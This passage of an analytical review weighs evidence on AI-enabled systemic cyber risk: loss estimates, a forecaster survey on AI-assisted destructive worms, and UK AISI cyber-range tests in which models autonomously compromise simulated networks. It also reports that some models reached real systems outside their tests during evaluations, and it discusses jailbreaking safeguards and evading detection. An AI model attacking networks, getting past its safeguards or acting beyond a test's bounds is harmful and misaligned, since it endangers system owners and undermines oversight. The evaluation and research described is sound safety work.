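All of these models describe one attack that ends, after which people recover. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI could leave no pause for recovery. If AI agents cause new damage faster than people can repair the old, the backlog grows and the disruption becomes in effect permanent. Suppose that attackers disable 12 sites a day and repair crews restore 10. After 30 days, 60 sites are out of action and the number is still rising. If the crews could restore 13 a day, no backlog would build up, so a small difference in repair speed can determine whether a disruption lasts for days or for months.

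The lead authors are Daria Bahrami of Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents and tests for them, and Amy Chang of the technology company Cisco. Their co-authors come from the same two companies and the research organisation RAND. They know the technology well, but both companies work in AI security and have some commercial interest in how serious the threat looks.

Bahrami and colleagues rely on both past cases and reasoning. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers showed that a cyberattack could physically destroy a 27-ton generator, but the test was specially arranged and had a single target. Replacing the largest grid transformers takes 18 months to three years. Bahrami and colleagues combine these facts into a scenario in which AI agents keep a regional power grid down for weeks. They acknowledge that nobody has tested such a scenario at scale and that there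 is no complete public example of an AI-run campaign of this kind.

The closest cases in the paper are two attacks on Iran, attributed to Israel, that disabled about 80% of the country's petrol stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. They show that a capable attacker can hit the same target twice, but they were two years apart, and the stations must have been working again in between. Ukraine recovered quickly from Russia's opening cyberattacks in 2022, according to the paper.

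Bahrami and colleagues say that their comparison is now "calculable", using AI test scores to measure the speed of attack. But those scores don't measure the number of successful attacks per day. The speed of attack is also unlikely to stay constant, because repairing a system often includes closing the flaw that let the attacker in, and the attacker then needs another. Bahrami and colleagues accept that defenders can also use AI to speed up repairs, but they expect attackers to have the advantage for now. Their argument is most convincing for equipment that takes years to replace, and weaker for computers that people can reinstall, as Maersk did after NotPetya.

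### The case that the estimates are too high

Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of past events that Halstead and Righetti used, thinks that people routinely overestimate catastrophic cyber losses. His *Rewriting History* (2026) extends the list to 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. By his count, 82% of the losses came from events between 1998 and 2004, and no event since 2009 has cost as much as the list's average of $14.8 billion. Losses in the worst year, 2003, were little more than $130 billion, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024. He concludes that economies could absorb considerably larger cyber losses than they have so far.

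He is also sceptical of Lloyd's scenarios, including one from 2015 in which a cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. He argues that with so little data, the results depend too much on extrapolation. Others share part of this concern. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* notes that reliable information about extreme incidents is scarce. It also cites an estimate of $8 billion for WannaCry, twice the top of Halstead and Righetti's range. *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds* reports that a researcher at Esma, the EU's securities regulator, got very different results when applying different statistical methods to the same records of past losses.

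Johansmeyer acknowledges that the same criticism applies to his own figures. Many of the largest come from Mi2g, the firm that critics accused of alarmism. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures before 2005 were ten times too high. In that case, losses in those years would fall to about $4 billion a year, against about $3 billion a year since, and the steep decline would almost disappear. Smaller past losses would support his other claim, that cyber catastrophes have so far cost much less than people feared. But a low total over 27 years does not limit how large the next event could be, and Johansmeyer accepts that a far more extreme one remains possible.

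Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Lloyd's handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums, and scenarios with large losses give companies a reason to buy cover. Johansmeyer works for Price Forbes Re, a reinsurance broker, and brokers benefit when investors are less afraid of backing cyber insurance. He told an industry audience that they held a "hyperbolised view of cyber war", according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Convergence 2025*. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to examine the assumptions before the totals.

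The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a different argument for smaller losses. As Bahrami and colleagues summarise it, cyber operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so a gain in one tends to reduce the other two. Precise and severe attacks usually need long preparation, while fast and very damaging ones tend to escape the attacker's control, as Russia's NotPetya attack did when it spread to Russian companies.

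This helps to explain why cyberattacks have been poor weapons for states that want a particular result at a particular time. It is less reassuring about systemic risk, because NotPetya's losses outside Ukraine occurred where control had failed. An attacker who doesn't care who suffers has less reason to give up speed or intensity for control. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to weaken the trade-off by letting attackers adapt quickly to each target while still choosing what to hit, but they leave open whether AI would remove it altogether.

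## What experts and forecasters expect

Past events and loss models don't reliably show how likely a major attack is, so Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked people to estimate how much the danger from destructive worms would grow if AI could do the hardest part of making one.

### Who answered, and what they judged

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid those who took part about $700 each. Some were experts on cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and the rest were superforecasters, people with very high scores in past tournaments for predicting geopolitical events. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second in December 2025 and January 2026. The second round covered only what attackers could do and would be willing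 to do, so the results on the chance of a major worm, yearly damage and release policies all date from summer 2025 and include at most eight experts.

Respondents gave a baseline estimate of the risk, assuming that AI did not improve. They also estimated the risk if a study at the end of 2025 found that leading AI models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit works on more than 10 million machines, needs no action by the victim, and gives the attacker remote control with at least administrator privileges. EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, is an example.

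A moderately skilled hacker here means one competent professional who can spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. Respondents thought the world had between 10,000 and 100,000 such people, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000. Respondents assumed that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards unless a question specified otherwise.

### Why the survey is about elite exploits

The survey was built around the claim that writing an elite exploit is much harder than everything else involved in making a destructive worm. Halstead and Righetti cite as part of their evidence that brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If tens of thousands of lone hackers could write one, the price would collapse.

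They also counted the elite exploits in a Google database of zero-days that attackers had used, and found about four between 2020 and 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The developers were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies, and one prize-winning security researcher. An AI model sorted the exploits, and nobody outside has checked the results. The numbers are also too small to show whether such exploits became easier to write in 2025 or investigators became better at spotting them.

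There is weaker evidence that the remaining work, beyond writing the exploit, is easy. Amateurs and criminals did little damage with the leaked NSA tools, and WannaCry contained many errors even though state hackers wrote it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months, depending on guesses about the size of the team. They expect a model that can write elite exploits to be good at the rest too, because both tasks depend on general programming ability. That seems plausible, but the hypothetical study covered only the exploit, so respondents had to decide for themselves how much AI would help with everything else.

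Expert reviewers thought some worms might do comparable damage without an elite exploit. If so, the danger would begin at a lower level of AI ability than the one in the survey. Halstead and Righetti accept that this is possible and leave it to future work.

### How the risk model works

The risk model has three parts: capability, willingness and damage. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by their resources. Capability is the chance that an attacker in a class could launch a destructive worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would do it if able. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any of the five is then

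1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so the product of the brackets is the chance that no class attacks. The expected loss for the year is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. AI's contribution is the expected loss recalculated with the capabilities that attackers would have after the imagined study, minus the baseline. The model counts only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might lead to better defences or to imitators.

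The table shows the baseline estimates. Each cell gives three percentages: the authors' own, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's.

| Attackers (estimated number) | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (about 1 million) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Lone professionals (10,000 to 100,000) | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
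| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups (100 to 1,000) | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| States such as North Korea and Iran (10 to 50) | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| The most capable states (about 5) | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

Some individuals would almost certainly release a destructive worm if they had one, but hardly any could make one. The most capable states have the skill, but a worm can damage the attacker's own country or its allies, as NotPetya did. North Korea has also found better ways to raise money. WannaCry's ransom addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers recently stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange.

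The widest disagreement is about criminal groups. Halstead and Righetti put these groups' willingness at 4%, while the median superforecaster put it at 90%. Halstead and Righetti reason that a worm that spreads too far attracts the police and can embarrass a government that normally leaves the group alone. Russia seldom prosecutes such hackers, but after the Colonial Pipeline attack caused a diplomatic incident, it arrested members of the group responsible. Individual answers ranged from nearly 0% to over 60% for every class of actor.

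These differences have a large effect on the baseline. With the medians in the table, the formula gives about a 4% chance of a major worm in a year on the authors' figures, 38% on the experts' and 26% on the superforecasters'. This is only a rough check, because combining medians is not the same as combining each person's answers. Almost all the risk in the experts' version comes from states, while most of the risk in the superforecasters' version comes from criminal groups and from states such as North Korea. For comparison, Halstead and Righetti calculate a historical rate of about 13% a year from the two attacks of 2017.

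The model also handles large classes badly. It assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, but in the imagined study a quarter of lone professionals can write the exploit and the rest cannot. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 lone professionals could complete a worm. If only one of the 10,000 wants to, there is a 2% chance that this person can. If 500 want to, and they are as skilled as the rest, about ten of them can, and an attack is close to certain. The model gives roughly 2% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model could considerably underestimate what AI adds to the risk from individuals.

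### What the respondents expected

Under the risk model, AI that met the condition would increase the expected loss from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The uncertainty is large, with the top of each group's 90% range ten to a hundred times the bottom.

Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate directly, without the model, the chance that at least one destructive worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. If AI met the condition, the median expert put the chance at 41%, about 3.5 times an implied baseline of about 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times an implied baseline of about 5%. The two groups agreed fairly closely on how much AI would multiply the risk, although their baselines differed.

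Their main reason was that there are many lone hackers, and they have less to lose than states. Some added that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. Others thought that if AI could help a lone hacker this much, it would also have strengthened criminal groups and states.

Another question covered the total damage from all destructive worms in 2026. The median expert's expected total rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from about $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti call this a two- to fivefold increase.

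They rightly find the baseline totals implausible. A baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion means at least one NotPetya's worth of damage every year, while the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. The survey's method probably explains part of the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median answer for $1 trillion to $10 trillion was about 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of losing $3 trillion adds $3 billion to the expected loss. Few people can tell a one-in-1,000 event from a one-in-10,000 event, yet the choice between them changes the total by billions.

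Answers to the question about a single $10 billion worm depend less on such tiny probabilities. From them, Halstead and Righetti calculate a baseline loss of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters, much closer to the record. The tripling is therefore better supported than the totals in the tens of billions.

### How much the agreement is worth

The authors' estimates and the median estimates of experts and superforecasters were mostly within a factor of ten of one another. Some of this agreement comes from the method. All three results from the risk model use the authors' damage range. Where evidence on capability was thin, Halstead and Righetti moved their figures towards the respondents'. Everyone who answered had also read the same 16-page briefing, a shortened draft of the GovAI report without the authors' estimates, and it probably influenced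 how they thought about elite exploits.

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge the survey's other weaknesses. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. The median of four experts is the average of the two middle answers, so it can shift a lot if one person changes their answer.

The usual argument for combining estimates is that individual errors cancel out. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence for this from political polls and prediction markets, but people who forecast elections regularly find out whether they were right. Major destructive worms are too rare for anyone to have had much practice predicting them. Most of these answers also can't be checked against an outcome, because they depend on a study that never took place.

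Within these limits, a survey can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but it can't supply a frequency that nobody has observed. It shows, for instance, that it would be useful to have better evidence on whether criminal groups would release worms. Halstead and Righetti offer their figures only as order-of-magnitude guides, but they put the bottom of their damage range at $10 billion in one place and $1 billion in another.

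### Closed release and a head start for defenders

The survey also compared three ways of releasing a model that met the condition. The default was open-weight release without safeguards. The alternatives were closed release with safeguards, and open-weight release after a four-month head start for defenders.

Halstead and Righetti specified the closed release as having moderate safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse requests to find flaws or write exploits. Five testers working for a week fail to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of topics, but ten testers working for two months find one. The developer aims to fix any new universal jailbreak within two weeks and guards the weights well enough to stop most individual thieves.

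In the head-start version, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security testers get the model without restrictions, while the public gets the safeguarded version. The developer publishes the weights after four months.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would make a $10 billion worm less likely than unrestricted open release would. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. Halstead and Righetti found no consensus on which policy was best.

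Respondents generally thought that the safeguards on a closed release would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. Even a developer that monitored requests would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. Many worried that a capable group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Respondents often doubted that a four-month head start was enough, given how much software defenders have to protect and how many flaws they might have to fix at once. Some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would undo most of the benefit.

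The effect of safeguards therefore depends on the source of the risk, which respondents disagreed about more than its size. Moderate safeguards could prevent much of the harm if lone hackers are the main danger, but would do little if states are. Two people could agree that AI adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss and still reach opposite conclusions about closed release.

The closed-release question also required respondents to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 was meaningfully better than Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published in July 2024. For that to be true, every capable developer would have had to keep its weights private, which is much more than one company or one country can bring about. The assumption doesn't hold today, because leading open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The answers suggest that respondents expected some benefit from a restriction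 that everyone followed, but they don't show what a restriction would achieve if other developers went on publishing their weights.

Halstead and Righetti allow for this elsewhere in their report. They advise developers to mainly consider the harm a model could do in its first 6 to 12 months, partly because attackers can switch to open-weight models once those catch up.

### Forecasts that dated quickly

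In the first round, respondents also predicted when AI would meet the condition. The GovAI report's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both pairs of dates now look late, and Halstead and Righetti themselves say the forecasts "now appear conservative" because Claude Mythos Preview proved far better at writing exploits than earlier models.

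Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has met the condition yet. Anthropic has reported powerful exploits by Mythos, but none had all the features of an elite exploit. Anthropic's own expert teams produced them with large computing budgets, whereas the condition concerns moderately skilled people working alone. The condition also assumes wide access, and when they wrote, nobody had released a version of Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would be enough to meet the condition.

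This mistake affects the survey's main results less, because respondents were told to assume that AI had the capability. Someone who wrongly expected it in 2031 could still be right about its effects. But the baseline assumed no further progress in AI, so it no longer describes the present. Comparing the results with that baseline shows how much risk has changed since 2025 only if AI is now close to having the capability.

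Other forecasts may have become outdated just as quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert gave only a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order may not count as restricting a first release, but it came much sooner than these forecasts suggested.

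### A broader survey

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a larger survey, of 111 national security experts, that used less precise questions. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, supported the project. More than eight in ten respondents said AI would "very likely" improve every kind of cyber defence in the survey, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but 57% said it was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. Respondents ranked AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities as its biggest cybersecurity risk by a wide margin.

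With 111 respondents, one person's answer affects the result much less than in the GovAI survey. But a majority view that attackers have the advantage does not show how large that advantage is or whether it could cause a systemic event. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary fraud or espionage.

### Official warnings

Government agencies can draw on classified intelligence that independent researchers lack. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement of 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) say they expect frontier models to exceed what industry currently anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. They write that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

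That sentence is about how fast AI is improving. The agency heads do not predict a catastrophe within months, and their statement gives no probabilities or loss estimates. They write that breaches will occur, and that preparation can stop them from growing into major operational and financial crises. They are trying to get company leaders to act, so their wording is a poor guide to how likely the worst outcomes are.

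The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more exact about likelihood. Its assessment team uses a fixed scale, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. On the standard British government version, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, "likely" about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" about 80% to 90%. The team's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The team combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

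The NCSC judges that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. The defence think tank RUSI reports this in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, its account of remarks by the agency's chief executive. This danger differs from the one in the GovAI survey because the flaws are already public, so attackers need no elite exploit, and the victims are organisations that have not patched or replaced old systems. The harm could still be systemic if many organisations run the same old software.

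The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally. If the agency meant "unlikely" in the formal sense, it sees up to about a one-in-three chance of a fundamental change. The risk can rise a great deal even if goals stay the same, since in the GovAI model, most of the individuals who might release a worm already want to and lack only the means.

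The agency's most widely reported warning is harder to interpret. The headline of the NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* (November 2026) describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported that the agency advised Britain to be prepared for such an attack and thought China was likely the best equipped to carry one out. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) called an attack "likely". These versions are not equivalent, because preparing for an event makes sense whether its probability is 10% or 70%. An attack on a single water company would also fulfil all of them, but it would not be systemic.

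The NCSC's tone has become more urgent. In its earlier assessment, which covered the period to 2027, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient. Its December 2026 post is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The agencies mainly recommend better security. The NCSC calls for urgent investment in resilience, and Constantin reported that its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "tech on the cheap". The Five Eyes cyber security agencies urge leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and practise recovery. They acknowledge that none of this is new. They do not discuss restricting AI models in their statement, but it is addressed to company leaders, who have no say over which models developers publish.

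## Controlled tests of autonomous attack

Controlled tests give AI models a simulated target and count how often they succeed. They measure what models can do now, whereas the GovAI survey asked people to suppose that a model had a certain ability. AISI, the UK government's testing body, has run such tests since 2023, before and after developers release their models. It sells neither models nor security products, so its results are easier to trust than a developer's own.

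### Short tasks and whole networks

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. Grading only requires checking whether the model produced the text.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks by the skill a person would need. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year's experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years'. Models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by late 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

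Breaking into a company takes many steps in a row, while even a task that demands ten years' experience can be short. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has a 95% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model would finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish about 72%. Real agents can go back and try again, so their success rates would be higher than this calculation suggests. But it helps to explain why a model can score well on short tasks and still fail at a whole attack, and why a small gain in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

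AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. The best known, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones and describes the final objective as stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

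### The Last Ones

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

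AISI soon reported better results. In a second round of tests, described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the seven steps of Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the gap between 3 successes and 6 may be partly luck. It is much clearer that by May 2026 two companies had models that could finish an attack no earlier model had finished.

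The Last Ones was an easy target, though. AISI had built a route through the network for models to find. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

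### How fast the ability has grown

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and AISI finds the length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. For example, if a model completes 80% of the tasks that would take an expert one hour, its "time horizon" at 80% reliability is one hour. If the experts' estimates were all double the true times, every time horizon would be double its true length, but the rate of growth would be the same.

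In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost six times a year, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Part of the difference may come from the period covered. The earlier trend went back to 2023, while the later one began in late 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

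Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Both succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set, even within the token limit. This made the measure unreliable, because AISI had no tasks long enough to show where the models start to fail. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore best read as applying to late 2024 through early 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI performs software tasks, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, so the fast growth was not limited to AISI's cyber tasks.

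### How large a jump Mythos was

Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe Mythos as a leap, and some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. The research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of how well models exploit software flaws into one index and plotted each model's score against its release date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of the difference between the two models came from a few newer, harder tests, because both scored close to the maximum on several older ones. In ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, models receive descriptions of 898 real flaws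 in widely used software and must try to take control of the affected program.

Some of the earlier disagreement about Mythos arose because there were two versions. Testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the organisations Anthropic selected received a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI attributes the successes on Cooling Tower to the stronger version, which may explain why AISI's second round of results was better than the first.

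Epoch AI's index includes AISI's short tasks and ranges, so it is only partly independent confirmation of AISI's results. The ranges contributed a good part of the jump in the index, but so did ExploitGym and two other tests that AISI did not run, and all of these results moved in the same direction.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. After Anthropic shared Mythos, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove a leap in capability, because Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a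 flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

Epoch AI also cites curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool. After its maintainers had used several other AI tools on it, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos could find. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, which would make it a poor test for comparing tools. Mozilla, by contrast, rated Mythos on a par with elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

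Epoch AI found the clearest improvement in exploit writing, which matters for systemic risk because Halstead and Righetti consider that step the bottleneck for destructive worms.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had become too easy for the best models within weeks of the first success. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to last. It represents the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, the aim was to see whether a model could discover a route through the network by itself. The designers had not planted one, so they could not be sure that one existed.

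AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The models' only objective was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and they received no help. The times and costs below come from the technical report, as given in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
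|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but most runs took far longer. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, so a longer series might well include failures. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is too large to be luck. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

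*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time AISI ran them. The network took five months to build, which some coverage misreported as the time people needed to do what AI did in five hours. AISI has published no comparison with human attackers. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference.

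The way the models worked also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about the target systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A model that only repeats known techniques becomes less useful as defenders learn to block them, so a model that can devise new ones is a more lasting problem.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, when it released the model in November. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems in the real world, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. They support it only on the second criterion, because AISI could not test the first on Zero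 Energy, a single simulated company.

### What the test left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI added tighter safeguards at launch. An ordinary customer who asks the public version to attack a network should therefore get much less help, though how much less depends on how well the safeguards hold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates these models, AISI reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best safeguards took far more effort to bypass than before. The Zero Energy result measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, or for someone OpenAI had approved to use it with fewer of them.

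The Zero Energy network had automated security software but no security team. In a large company, people watch for suspicious activity and can disconnect a machine or shut off an account. On Zero Energy, an alert had no effect unless the software acted on it automatically. The result therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

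A separate evaluation gives some reason to think this gap is important. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of short tasks on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%. Yet GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy on AISI's range, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The improvement that let GPT-6 Astra do so apparently did little to help it stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also illustrate how little short tasks can reveal about longer ones, since it scored 94% on Irregular's short network attack tasks.

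An error in AISI's network setup also made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. AISI says they in effect started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

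The network's size could have made the attack either easier or harder. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual today. It had no real users and no cloud services. A model had less to search, but it also had no forgotten old systems to exploit and no employees to deceive. The protection was weaker than it could have been, because the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The missing updates are fairly realistic, since many real companies are at least two months behind.

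Irregular also judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." This seems to contradict AISI's conclusion, since AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened and the same model completed it in every finished run. However, the two organisations used different targets, and neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened" has a standard meaning. The safest reading is that GPT-6 Astra can take over some networks that follow much of the standard advice, but can't yet take over the best-protected ones.

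### A floor, and what it implies for real organisations

AISI responds to these limits by calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that passes the test can do at least this much, and could do better with a larger token budget, better software around it or a person steering it. In an earlier test, Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might supply what a model lacks.

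AISI's results show the minimum the models can do under test conditions, but not the minimum danger to a real company. A larger budget and a human partner would make the real danger greater than the test suggests, while a security team would reduce it because they could stop an attack that succeeded on Zero Energy. The results cannot show which effect is larger.

In advice quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British organisations, particularly those that do not meet the government's security standards. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable.

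That wording is looser than the agency's formal probability scale, and "a proportion" could mean a few per cent of networks or most of them. The reasoning is sound, since many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy. Evidence from the summer of 2026 supports this. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic means, such as login details left exposed, and did not need the kind of original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy.

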